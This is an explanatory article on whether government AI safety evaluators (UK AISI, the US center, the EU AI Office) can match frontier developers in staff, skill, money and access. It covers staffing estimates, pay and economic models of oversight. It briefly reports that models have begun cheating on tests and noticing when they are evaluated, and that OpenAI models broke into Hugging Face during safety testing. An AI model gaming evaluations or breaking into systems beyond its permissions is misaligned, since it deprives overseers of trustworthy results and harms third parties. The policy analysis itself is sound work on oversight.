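# Staffing Parity Between AI Developers and Government Safety Evaluators

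## What staffing parity means and what government evaluators do

Staffing parity, in AI governance, is the idea that the public bodies that check the safety of advanced AI should match the companies they check in the number or skill of their staff. These companies are frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Government evaluators are public employees who test models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, or who judge a developer's evidence about either. The best-known teams are in the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small center at the US Commerce Department, which was renamed from CAISI to CAISSI in autumn 2026.

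Government evaluation teams have dozens of people, or a few hundred at most, while AI developers have thousands. Whether such small teams can oversee these companies, and whether equal numbers would help, depends on what should be equal and on which parts of an evaluator's work are limited by a lack of people rather than by something else.

### Four kinds of parity

Headcount parity means that the government has as many evaluators as the developer has safety staff. To match a company with 300 safety researchers, an agency would need 300 evaluators. The target is hard to define because companies have no common rule for which engineers count as safety staff, and one agency usually evaluates several companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. If their safety teams were all of similar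 size, an agency that matched one of them would still have only about one evaluator for every five safety staff across the companies.

Expertise parity means that government staff can understand and challenge the developer's technical work, regardless of how many staff there are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes close to this in its senior leadership. It says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

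An agency with resource parity would have enough money and computing power to run as many trials on a model as the developer's own safety team does. AISI, with £66 million a year and priority access to large public computing facilities, is closer to this than CAISI, which receives $10 million a year according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Access parity means that evaluators see what the developer's own safety staff see. OpenAI went some way towards it in 2025 when it gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails, as described in its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

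An evaluator can have any of these without the others. CAISI was tiny compared with OpenAI, but its staff had the skill and some of the access needed to find two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI had money and staff, but it had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week before release, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) noted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

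A government could also hire enough people without getting the skills it needs. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes how regulators struggle to recruit specialists because the private sector pays more. A hiring drive at civil service salaries might therefore fill every post without attracting those specialists. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) lists eight kinds of expert that a government would need in an AI emergency, from red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to hardware engineers, and finds that most of the critical expertise is outside government.

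### An evaluation from start to finish

Evaluations in Britain and the United States begin with a voluntary agreement, which gives the developer a large say in the terms. Charnock and colleagues group those terms into the depth of access to the model, the information that comes with it, and the time allowed. Black-box access lets evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers, while white-box access lets them inspect and alter its internal workings and train it further, which can bring out dangerous abilities that prompting misses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators have often had closer to a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that a team with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

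More staff would partly make up for a short testing window. They would help much less where several groups of testers share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, because the cap doesn't rise with the number of testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) includes a complaint about this kind of shared access.

Once the team has access, it decides what to test for. The UK AI Security Institute's 2024 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes this stage in unusual detail. The institute's staff start with a risk model, which sets out the steps by which an AI ability could lead to real harm, and choose tests that correspond to those steps. If the worry is about novices, the prompts should resemble what novices write. Building a risk model takes specialists in biology or hacking, and often sensitive information about the people who might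 do the harm. A government may well know more about those people than the company does.

Building AISI's first test suites took thousands of hours, according to *Our First Year*, a review by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer at the time. Views differ on whether this work will need repeating. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has estimated the cost of CAISI's work, expects a finished suite to run for many years before it needs major changes, which would free its builders for other jobs. But testers told Axios in July 2026 that models had outgrown the routine cyber tests, and the head of one testing company, EquiStamp, said that a harder version would require his team to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Their accounts suggest that building tests will be a permanent expense, at least in cybersecurity.

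Evaluators usually connect the model to software that lets it use tools and recover from errors, then give it a long task, such as finding text they have hidden on a target computer. They also vary the prompts and settings, because a poor score can result from a badly designed test rather than a weak model. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that its methods were still far from drawing out everything a determined user could.

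At that time AISI was piloting a system of tiers:

- Automated tests come first. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- A worrying result leads to one to two weeks of more manual work, with attacks devised for that particular model and some probing by experts.
- After a large jump in ability, or troubling findings in the manual work, the team turns to full expert red-teaming and sometimes to studies that measure how much better people do a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. These can take several weeks.

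The automated tests need little labor and depend mostly on computing power, but staffing limits the more demanding tests. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of auditing regimes in nine high-risk industries, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) assume that some tests of advanced AI would need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat.

Scores mean little until someone has read the transcripts. The Institute for Progress describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it reached an answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organization METR, told Axios that models have started to cheat more and to notice when they are being evaluated. Evaluators therefore also have to judge whether a model would behave the same way in ordinary use. This work is slow and requires skilled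 people, and it is probably the step where extra trained staff would help most.

The findings go to the developer and to the evaluators' own government. In 2025, staff from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI met about once a week. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes daily contact at critical phases and internal documents that let testers target likely weak points. Both accounts come from the companies, and the partnerships reflect well on them, though AISI also called the in-depth access necessary for the work.

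After voluntary testing, the developer decides whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards, and the government decides whether to intervene by other means. Ilott and Leung state that AISI's tests are not safety certificates and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. Hiring more evaluators would not change who makes these decisions.

### Testing, reviewing, inspecting and enforcing

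Oversight can involve other jobs besides testing models, and different jobs need different people. Testing requires both machine learning engineers and specialists in the danger being tested for. According to Stein and colleagues, technical specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex medical devices directly.

Reviewing a developer's own evidence probably takes fewer people, since the company has already run the tests. But the reviewers must be skilled enough to notice what is missing. For example, a developer might report only the results it got with its safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Review also depends on how much the company shares. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict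 the company's internal results.

Inspecting conduct means checking whether a company follows its own safety policy, how it guards its models, and what happened in an accident. Leicht's *Send them in* calls on the US government to secure outside evaluators access to the companies for this purpose, both after incidents and as routine oversight. The case grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. A check just before public release comes too late to prevent such harm. The work suits investigators and security auditors who can read logs and interview employees. Stein and colleagues think private firms could do much of it under public supervision, but would leave the most sensitive model tests to the government.

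Enforcing a rule requires legal powers and the lawyers and case officers to use them. Neither AISI nor CAISI has the power to stop a release based on its tests. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where one federal agency both runs the crash tests and sets the national standards. Even when testing is mandatory, its effect can depend on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to require CAISI evaluations before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation was unfinished by the deadline. Such a rule would work only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

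A comparison between an agency's total staff and a company's safety staff doesn't distinguish between these jobs. Twenty engineers may be enough to review evidence from five companies but far too few to test every model those companies produce.

### Asymmetry, capacity and capture

Information asymmetry, a term from economics, means here that the developer knows things about its model and its conduct that the overseer does not. The Institute for Progress sees a large asymmetry between the AI industry and the US government, because competition keeps much of the knowledge about frontier capabilities secret and the rest tends to circulate among experts without reaching officials. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a similar complaint that much of the best information about the causes of AI progress stays inside the companies. Evaluators can close part of the gap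 by running their own tests, but they cannot discover an unreported incident that way. A formal theory addresses how much a small team can achieve by checking selectively.

Bureaucratic capacity is an agency's ability to carry out its tasks, given its staff, skills, money, data and organization. ABC News reported that by November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. These are problems of organization, and hiring more testers would not by itself fix them.

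Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates, or to share their outlook, even without bribery. Chan told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, testers have to stay on good terms with them. He was talking about third-party evaluators, but government teams that rely on voluntary access have a similar reason to be tactful. Private evaluators also sign contracts with the companies they assess, which the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan identified as a conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

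Recruitment can also reduce evaluators' independence. Hiring former employees of AI companies is a quick way for a government to move toward expertise parity, but they may bring the companies' assumptions with them. None of this is evidence that capture has occurred at AISI or CAISSI. According to ABC News, though, some critics fear that CAISSI's findings could be muted in deference to the industry now that its officials report informally to a White House office.

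### What people have called for

Explicit calls for headcount parity with developers are hard to find. Most proposals are for more capacity instead. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay about CAISI under its original name, calls for the federal government to have a "robust capacity" to evaluate frontier models, and OpenAI itself has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

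Proposals that give a number base it on the evaluators' tasks or the staffing of other public bodies, not on the developers' staff. The Institute for Progress estimated that all the tasks the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI would together cost at least $84 million a year, and compared its staffing assumptions with those of peer bodies such as AISI. Stein and colleagues come closest to a parity claim, but they mean parity with other regulators. They argue that AI auditing needs roughly the same number of staff, share of technical staff and level of access as public bodies in industries with similar risks and market concentration, which would mean hundreds of people for a jurisdiction the size of the United States. They call their estimates rough, and they report how many people those regulators employ without measuring whether that number was enough.

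## How many people work on each side

In 2026 the UK's AISI had a little over 100 technical staff, the safety unit of the EU's AI Office had just over 40 people, and the US center probably had around 30. Together, the three bodies had about 170 people. They answer to different governments and mostly test the same few companies' models. The comparable figure for the companies depends heavily on who counts as safety staff.

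### The American center

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund to spend across fiscal 2025 and 2026. The appropriation plus half the loan equals $15 million, which the Institute for Progress treats as the center's budget for the year. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, and in November ABC News put the allocation at $10 million a year. If nothing has replaced the loan, CAISI now has a third less money than it did in fiscal 2026.

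CAISI's staff numbers are less certain, but two rough methods give similar estimates. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from summer 2026, reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. If that comparison counts only technical staff, CAISI had about 30.

The other method divides the center's budget by the cost per employee. The Institute for Progress estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, or roughly $450,000 with further overheads, outside contractors and computing. At the higher rate, $15 million would pay for 33 people and $10 million for 22. If the center spent nothing on contractors or computing, $15 million would pay for about 43. These figures assume salaries near the top of the ordinary federal scale, so a team with many junior staff could be larger. A range of 20 to 45 seems reasonable,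 and the ratios below use 30.

A team of that size is vulnerable to a few departures. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials, about a tenth of the staff on this estimate, out of the center. The center may not replace them quickly, since NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, stated on its hiring page at the end of September that the center's Frontier Assessment team was not recruiting.

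### The British institute and the European office

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. This count excludes AISI's policy, operations and strategy teams. The Institute for Progress assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, in line with AISI and similar organizations. At that ratio, AISI would have another 10 to 17 support staff, not counting policy staff.

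Probably fewer than 100 AISI staff could test a new model, though. The institute also researches how to align and control AI systems and how to make society more resilient to them, so some of its technical staff do that work rather than run evaluations.

AISI's website advertises funding of £66 million a year, which was its budget for 2025/26. DSIT (2025) planned to reduce this to £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations", although it described its figures as a guide. Before October 2026, then, the government was not planning for the institute to grow.

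HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 Budget, but did not state how many years the money would cover. *Budget Bytes*, by techUK, which represents technology companies and had asked for the increase, also gave the sum without a period. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would add £40 million a year, raising AISI's annual budget to £100 million. Over five years, it would add £24 million a year.

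The AI Security Institute (AISI) now has about £600,000 of funding for each technical employee. At the same ratio, an extra £40 million a year would support about 67 more. But AISI could spend the extra money on other things, and it listed no technical vacancies on its careers page in November.

Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's money, while ABC News put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. The ratios differ mostly because of the loan, which raises CAISI's budget from $10 million to $15 million. Six times $15 million is $90 million, and eight times $10 million is $80 million. At about $1.33 to the pound, these are close to AISI's old and new annual budgets. Neither ratio seems to include the extra £120 million. The gap is wider as a share of total government spending. The Institute for Progress calculates that the US would have to spend $850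 million a year to match the share that the UK spends on AI evaluation.

Budget ratios are a poor substitute for staff ratios. AISI has six times the money but not six times the staff, partly because it has set aside more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

The EU's AI Office is the largest of the three bodies by total staff, but most of its staff work outside its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that the office employed more than 140 people in 2026, including over 40 in the safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. A majority of the safety unit had technical backgrounds,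 particularly in cybersecurity, so it had at least 21 technical staff and perhaps many more.

### Who counts as safety staff at a company

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ people who do the same kind of work as government evaluators. They test models for dangerous capabilities, try to break safeguards, and study whether a model behaves as its makers intend. A narrow definition of safety staff would count only these people. This definition matches AISI's own research areas, so the ratio would compare similar jobs.

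A broad definition would add the engineers who build and maintain safeguards, the security staff who stop outsiders from stealing a model, the teams that detect and ban abusive users, and the policy staff who write the company's safety rules. There is a good case for including them, because an evaluator who judges a developer's evidence has to assess the work of all these people, not only the researchers'. But the broad definition also includes people whose work has little to do with oversight of advanced AI. A security engineer, for example, might spend one month protecting customers' payment details and the next protecting the model.

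Some jobs fit neither definition neatly. Researchers who train a model to follow instructions make it both safer and a better product, so one company could list them as safety staff and another as product staff. Some of the people who secure Google DeepMind's models may work for other parts of Google. A developer that hires an outside firm to attack its models also gets safety work done without adding to its headcount.

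The government counts are also incomplete. The Institute for Progress expects other US agencies to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, since they already have the specialists, but those specialists wouldn't be counted among CAISSI's staff. Neither side's headcount includes AI agents, which can also do some of the work.

Government teams also have to divide their time among several companies. CAISI's work also covers foreign and openly released models, so not all of its staff are available for the leading American developers.

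### The ratios

Frontier developers would need few safety staff each to outnumber the government evaluators. There are roughly five such developers, so together they outnumber AISI's 100 technical staff if they average more than about 20 safety staff each (100 ÷ 5). The threshold is about 8 for the EU safety unit (40 ÷ 5) and 6 for CAISSI (30 ÷ 5). It would be surprising if companies with thousands of employees averaged only six people working on safety.

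The companies outnumber the evaluators by a margin that depends on how safety staff are defined. If a typical developer had 50 safety staff on the narrow definition and 300 on the broad one, five such developers would have 250 (5 × 50) or 1,500 (5 × 300). The figures of 50 and 300 are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of any company's staff.

| Government team | Staff | Company safety staff per government employee, narrow definition | Company safety staff per government employee, broad definition |
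|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical staff | 100 | 250 ÷ 100 = 2.5 | 1,500 ÷ 100 = 15 |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | 40 | 250 ÷ 40 = 6.3 | 1,500 ÷ 40 = 37.5 |
| CAISSI, estimated staff | 30 | 250 ÷ 30 = 8.3 | 1,500 ÷ 30 = 50 |

Changing the definition multiplies every ratio of company to government staff by six, which is more than the difference between the American and British teams. Any single ratio someone quotes therefore depends heavily on their choice of definition, whether or not they mention it.

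The comparison also changes if a government team concentrates on one company at a time. On the narrow definition, AISI would have two technical staff for every safety researcher at a developer that employs 50. It couldn't keep all of them on that developer for long, and many have the wrong specialty for any given test. Still, a team too small to watch five companies continuously may be large enough to examine one model intensively, if the other companies don't release models in the same week.

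CAISSI has much less room to do this. With 30 people, it would be smaller than the one developer even on the narrow definition, which puts the developer at 50. The upper estimate of CAISSI's size, 45, is also below that.

### What each side pays

The Institute for Progress bases its cost estimate on a federal salary of $195,200. This was the highest salary in the Washington area in 2025 under the General Schedule, the ordinary pay scale for US federal employees. NIST has special authority to pay senior scientists more, and the institute expects CAISSI would need to use this authority to compete with industry for team leaders and senior researchers.

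British pay is lower than the American figure. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Workstream Lead* to run one of its research teams at £125,000 to £135,000 (about $166,000 to $180,000 at $1.33 to the pound), and indicated that new entrants should expect the bottom of the range. The job requires a record of leading advanced technical or scientific work.

AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to its employees' pensions, which is generous by private-sector standards. On a salary of £125,000, that would be about £36,000 a year if all of it were base salary. But AISI pays its technical staff partly through a "technical talent allowance", which doesn't count towards the pension.

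The companies' pay advantage is probably larger than salary comparisons suggest, because companies can also offer shares. An employee who joins before a company's value rises may gain more from the shares than from the salary, and a government can offer nothing equivalent.

Matching industry pay on a fixed budget would mean hiring fewer people. If a developer paid twice the federal figure, or $390,400, and CAISSI matched it, each technical employee would cost about $545,000 instead of $350,000, assuming overheads stayed at about $155,000 per person. Before any spending on contractors or computing, $15 million would then pay for about 28 people rather than 43, so the center would move further from headcount parity even as it came closer to expertise parity.

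Offering the higher salary only to the people who are hardest to recruit would cost much less than matching a developer's entire safety staff. Doubling the pay of ten specialists would cost just under $2 million a year, but even that is about a fifth of CAISI's current appropriation and would be hard to afford without more money.

### Recruiting against industry

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that hiring people into government is hard, and that hiring testing experts is harder because they could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop reported that he wanted CAISI to be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" and agreed that the center would benefit from more resources.

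A tour of duty presumably means a few years of public service before a return to industry. The loss of pay is therefore temporary, and the arrangement could bring in people who have recently worked on the models they will be testing. But turnover would be constant. If all 30 of CAISI's staff served for two years, it would need 15 recruits a year just to stay the same size, and each would take time to learn the job. Someone who expects to go back to an AI company also has a reason not to antagonize it. Tours of duty would probably work better alongside a permanent core staff than in place of one.

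In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, described several obstacles besides pay. Rigid promotion rules frustrate staff. Anonymized applications and standard interview panels, meant to make hiring fairer, can make it harder to identify people with rare technical skills. Slow security vetting can keep experts who haven't lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings.

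AISI has found ways around some of these rules. Wallich mentions a pilot scheme called "Class Approvals", which speeds up hiring while keeping interviews and oversight. The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. But according to the advertisement for workstream leads, that job came without visa sponsorship and required a security clearance that usually depends on at least two years of recent UK residence. Those conditions would exclude many of the world's AI researchers, whatever the salary.

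Governments can instead offer unusual work. AISI promises recruits early access to several companies' models, research free from commercial pressure, and opportunities to publish. Wallich thinks the mission attracts strong candidates, and AISI's growth to more than 100 technical staff supports that view. Keeping staff may be a separate problem. Geoffrey Irving's experience at AI companies was part of AISI's claim to expertise, but in November 2026 its careers page listed him as its former chief scientist.

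CAISI has also attracted prominent researchers. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But working there has become less attractive in some ways. According to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as director in April 2026, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June, the administration halted the center's publications. Researchers who take a large pay cut to join CAISI could now lose the job because of a past employer, and the public may never see their work.

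## What an outnumbered overseer can and cannot learn

A government team can be far smaller than a developer's safety staff and still learn what it needs if a limited number of checks would reveal it. Economists studied this problem long before advanced AI, mostly with monopolies in mind. They distinguish between hidden information, which the firm knows and the overseer doesn't, and hidden action, which is something the firm does or fails to do where the overseer can't see it.

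In AI, hidden information might be a developer's internal finding that its new model, with the safeguards removed, can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Evaluators with good access could discover this themselves by running the same kind of test on the model. A hidden action might be a developer's decision to skip half the checks in its own safety policy to meet a launch date. The finished model may look the same either way, so evaluators would have to read logs or interview employees to find out. Doubling the number of testers would therefore help evaluators detect the dangerous capability but do almost nothing to reveal the skipped checks.

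### The cost of knowing less than the firm

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) works out the best policy for a regulator that doesn't know a monopoly's costs. The regulator asks the firm what its costs are, then sets the price and a subsidy based on the answer. Because the firm knows how its answer will be used, it has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

Suppose a city wants 100 units of some service. The firm's cost is either $6 or $10 a unit, and only the firm knows which. If the city pays $10 a unit, it always gets the service, but a low-cost firm makes a profit of $400. If it pays $6, a high-cost firm refuses to supply anything. The city can improve on both by offering to buy all 100 units from a firm that reports low costs, but only 50, at $10 each, from a firm that reports high costs. A low-cost firm that lied would make $200 (50 × $4), so the city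 has to pay it only $200 above its costs to get a truthful report. But the city gets only half the service it wanted when costs really are high.

Economists call the $200 an information rent. The city could reduce it further by buying even less from a high-cost firm, but it would then lose more of the service. A regulator that knows less than the firm must leave the firm an advantage or accept a worse outcome, and usually does some of both. *Regulating a Monopoly with Quality Choice under Asymmetric Information* extends the model to a firm that also chooses its product's quality, and finds that quantity and quality are both lower than they would be if the regulator knew the costs. Safety is arguably a kind of quality, which makes the result a little more relevant to AI.

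*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) combines hidden information with hidden action. The regulator can see what the firm spent, but can't tell whether a low figure came from hard work or an easy job. A fixed payment lets the firm keep whatever it saves, so it works hard, but a firm with an easy job also makes a large profit. Reimbursing actual costs removes that profit, along with any reason to economize. The regulator does best by offering a choice of contracts that let the most efficient firms keep all their savings and the others only part.

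An AI evaluator who finds few ways around a model's safeguards similarly has difficulty telling whether the developer worked hard on them or the model was easy to secure. The difference matters because the next model may be harder to secure.

Governments don't usually pay AI developers to be honest, and Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, studied what a regulator should do when it can't make payments. Under certain conditions the best policy is a price cap, and sometimes the best cap is so low that the highest-cost firms leave the market. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a uniform rule, such as requiring the same safeguards for every model above some level of ability. It would be too strict for some models and too lax for others, and an overseer that knew more could adjust it to each model.

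The economic models describe regulators who control prices, which AISI and CAISI don't, so only the general trade-off carries over. The firm's advantage still depends on what the overseer doesn't know, so hiring another evaluator reduces that advantage only if they find out something their colleagues hadn't.

### How many checks are enough

Overseers rarely need to check everything, because a firm will behave if it expects to lose at least as much from cutting a corner as it would gain. A simple model gives a rough idea of how many staff this takes. Suppose a firm gains g each time it cuts a corner. The overseer checks a share c of the firm's decisions at random, each check of a bad decision has a probability q of exposing it, and the firm then pays a penalty F. The expected penalty is c × q × F, so cutting corners does not pay when:

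c × q × F ≥ g

Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 50. The firm makes 200 safety-relevant decisions a year, and each government employee can check five of them. If a check succeeds with probability 0.4, the overseer has to check half the decisions for the expected penalty to equal the gain (0.5 × 0.4 × 50 = 10). That takes 100 checks, or 20 employees. If more skilled staff raise the probability to 0.8, checking a quarter of the decisions is enough (0.25 × 0.8 × 50 = 10), which takes 50 checks, or 10 employees.

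| Situation | Share of decisions to check | Checks a year | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (g = 10, F = 50, q = 0.4, 200 decisions) | 50% | 100 | 20 |
| Checks succeed twice as often (q = 0.8) | 25% | 50 | 10 |
| Firm doubles its safety staff but makes the same decisions | 50% | 100 | 20 |
| Firm makes twice as many decisions (400) | 50% | 200 | 40 |
| Gain from cutting a corner doubles (g = 20) | 100% | 200 | 40 |
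| No penalty (F = 0) | No share is enough | – | No number is enough |

The calculation doesn't use the firm's headcount. A developer with 50 safety staff and one with 500 would each require 20 government employees if both made 200 decisions a year. A larger company probably makes more decisions, so headcount may be a rough guide to the overseer's work. It would become a worse guide if AI agents let a company make twice as many decisions with the same staff, because the overseer's work would double while the staffing ratio stayed the same.

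The penalty matters as much as the checks. With q at 0.4, a penalty below 25 is too small to deter the firm even if the overseer checks every decision once, and with no penalty, hiring more people makes no difference. Since AISI and CAISI can't block a release, a developer that ignores their findings risks little beyond bad publicity or the loss of government business. Both count towards F, but bad publicity is a threat only if evaluators publish their findings, which CAISI no longer does.

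Evaluators can be useful even without a penalty. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, presumably because it wanted a secure product. The model applies to cases where the developer doesn't want the overseer to look.

The overseer also needs a minimum level of skill. If q falls below 0.2 in this example, the overseer cannot deter the firm even by checking all 200 decisions. A second check would help if it caught what the first one missed, but two employees with the same gap in their knowledge will tend to miss the same things. A government in that position would do better to train its staff, or hire a few people with different expertise, than to hire more people with the same expertise.

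An overseer can also save work by choosing where to look. In Baron and Besanko's model in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984), the regulator audits a firm that reports its costs will be high, which is the report a dishonest firm would want to make, and orders a refund if the costs turn out to be lower. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent might be a developer's claim that a model is too weak to need strong safeguards. If only 40 of the 200 decisions involved such a claim, checking half of those 40 would take 20 checks and four employees.

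This works only if the developer has little to gain by cheating on the other 160 decisions. The checks also have to be hard to predict, since a developer that knew which decisions the overseer would examine could cut corners on the rest. Voluntary agreements make prediction easier if they settle in advance what evaluators will see.

All of these numbers are invented, and real overseers can only guess at g and q. Economists have better evidence on what happens when the amount of checking changes, having measured the effects of losing bank examiners in the United States and of adding pollution inspections in Gujarat.

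### Making the developer prove its case

Instead of looking for problems itself, an overseer can require the developer to prove that its model is safe. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why this can lead a firm to reveal information it would rather withhold.

If each developer can prove its model's score on a reliable safety test, and the overseer treats silence as a bad sign, the developer with the best score will disclose it to avoid being grouped with the others. The developer with the second-best score then has the best score among those still silent, so it also gains by disclosing. The same reasoning applies to each remaining developer except the one with the worst score, which gains nothing by disclosing because its silence already reveals that it scored worst.

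The overseer now has to verify evidence rather than search for it, which takes much less labor. In the checking model with q = 0.8, if the developer's records let each government employee make 20 checks a year instead of five, the overseer would need two or three people instead of 10.

For this to work, the overseer still needs staff skilled enough to detect false or missing evidence, and the developer must face consequences for withholding evidence. When OpenAI gave METR an assurance about its internal results instead of the results themselves, METR could draw its own conclusions, but it had no power to delay the model until OpenAI provided more. A rule that no company may release a model without adequate evidence would shift the burden of proof to the developer, while a request for evidence under a voluntary agreement does so only weakly.

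### Hazards that the developer hasn't found

Developers of advanced AI often don't know whether their models are dangerous, although the argument from disclosure also assumes that they do. They train a model without specifying each of its abilities in advance, and they learn what it can do by testing it, as the government does. CAISI found previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI didn't intend for its models to break into Hugging Face.

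A company can't disclose a hazard that it hasn't discovered. If it reports nothing, the overseer can't tell whether it is hiding something, has looked carefully and found nothing, or hasn't looked in the right place. Treating silence as evidence of guilt would punish careful companies along with the others. A duty to disclose could even discourage companies from looking hard for hazards, because they would have to report whatever they found.

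Penalties also work less well here than against deliberate corner-cutting. A government could make developers pay for any harm their models cause, which would give them a reason to search for hazards. But a company might think a disaster too unlikely to be worth much effort, or might go bankrupt long before it had paid for one.

Selective checking fails for a different reason, which is that it can find unknown hazards only in the decisions it covers. Checking a quarter of a developer's decisions can improve the other three quarters, because the developer doesn't know which ones will be checked, but any undiscovered hazards in the unchecked decisions remain. With q at 0.8, the 10 employees who were enough to deter corner-cutting would find only a fifth of the unknown hazards (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). Finding 80% of them would mean examining all 200 decisions, which would take 40 employees. A second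 full examination, by people whose mistakes were unrelated to those of the first group, would raise the figure to 96% and the staff to 80.

| Purpose of the checks (q = 0.8) | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| Deter deliberate corner-cutting | 10 |
| Find 80% of hazards unknown to the developer | 40 |
| Find 96% of them | 80 |

The second group of 40 finds only a fifth as many hazards as the first, so it might not be worth the money for an ordinary product, but it could easily be worth it if one of the remaining hazards might help someone start a pandemic. The evaluators' independence matters as well as their number. If government evaluators use the developer's own tests, they will mostly rediscover what the developer already knows. They add more when they bring knowledge the company lacks, such as intelligence about likely attackers.

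None of this is a reason to match the developer's headcount exactly, since the amount of searching needed depends on what the model can do and how many people might misuse it. Some of the searchers could also work for universities or private testing companies. And if the developer limits access to the model, a larger team may spend much of its time waiting. Even so, the possibility of unknown hazards is the strongest reason for a government to want large independent teams. Clever audits and heavy penalties can make a company reveal the hazards it knows about, but someone has to search for the ones it hasn't found.

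### Agencies that depend on the firms they regulate

In these models the overseer carries out whatever policy it chooses. *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (Huber and McCarty, 2004) considers agencies that aren't capable enough to do that, and concludes that low capacity also weakens officials' incentive to follow the law.

Huber and McCarty explain the mechanism in a companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*. A legislature sets limits on policy, and an agency tries to carry it out but may miss its target. If the result falls outside the limits, the legislature detects this with some probability and imposes a penalty, much as the overseer does in the checking model. The legislature can see only the result, not what the agency attempted. A capable agency can therefore avoid the penalty by trying to comply, but an incapable one may fail and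 be penalized anyway, so it has less reason to try. When the expected penalty is fairly small, doubling the agency's largest possible error halves how far a law can move the agency from what its officials would otherwise have done.

The same reasoning might apply to AI developers. If companies can't reliably control how their models behave, careful ones may be punished almost as often as careless ones, and penalties will do less to encourage care.

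Huber and McCarty also found that politicians can become trapped with weak agencies because they have little incentive to reform them. Their model covers whole political systems, and their examples of low capacity include corruption and employees who don't turn up for work, so it shouldn't be applied directly to AISI or CAISI. But a milder version of the trap is plausible. Congress kept the small American center's funding flat for three years, while the British government promised more money to an institute that already had a record of results. These cases differ in many other ways, so they can't show that capacity was the reason.

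Another risk is that an agency has enough staff but gets most of its knowledge from the industry. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, notes that scholars since Max Weber have seen expertise as a fundamental reason for having agencies. Weber worried that officials would know so much more than politicians that politicians couldn't control them. Nolan McCarty's *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) considers fields where firms know more than officials do.

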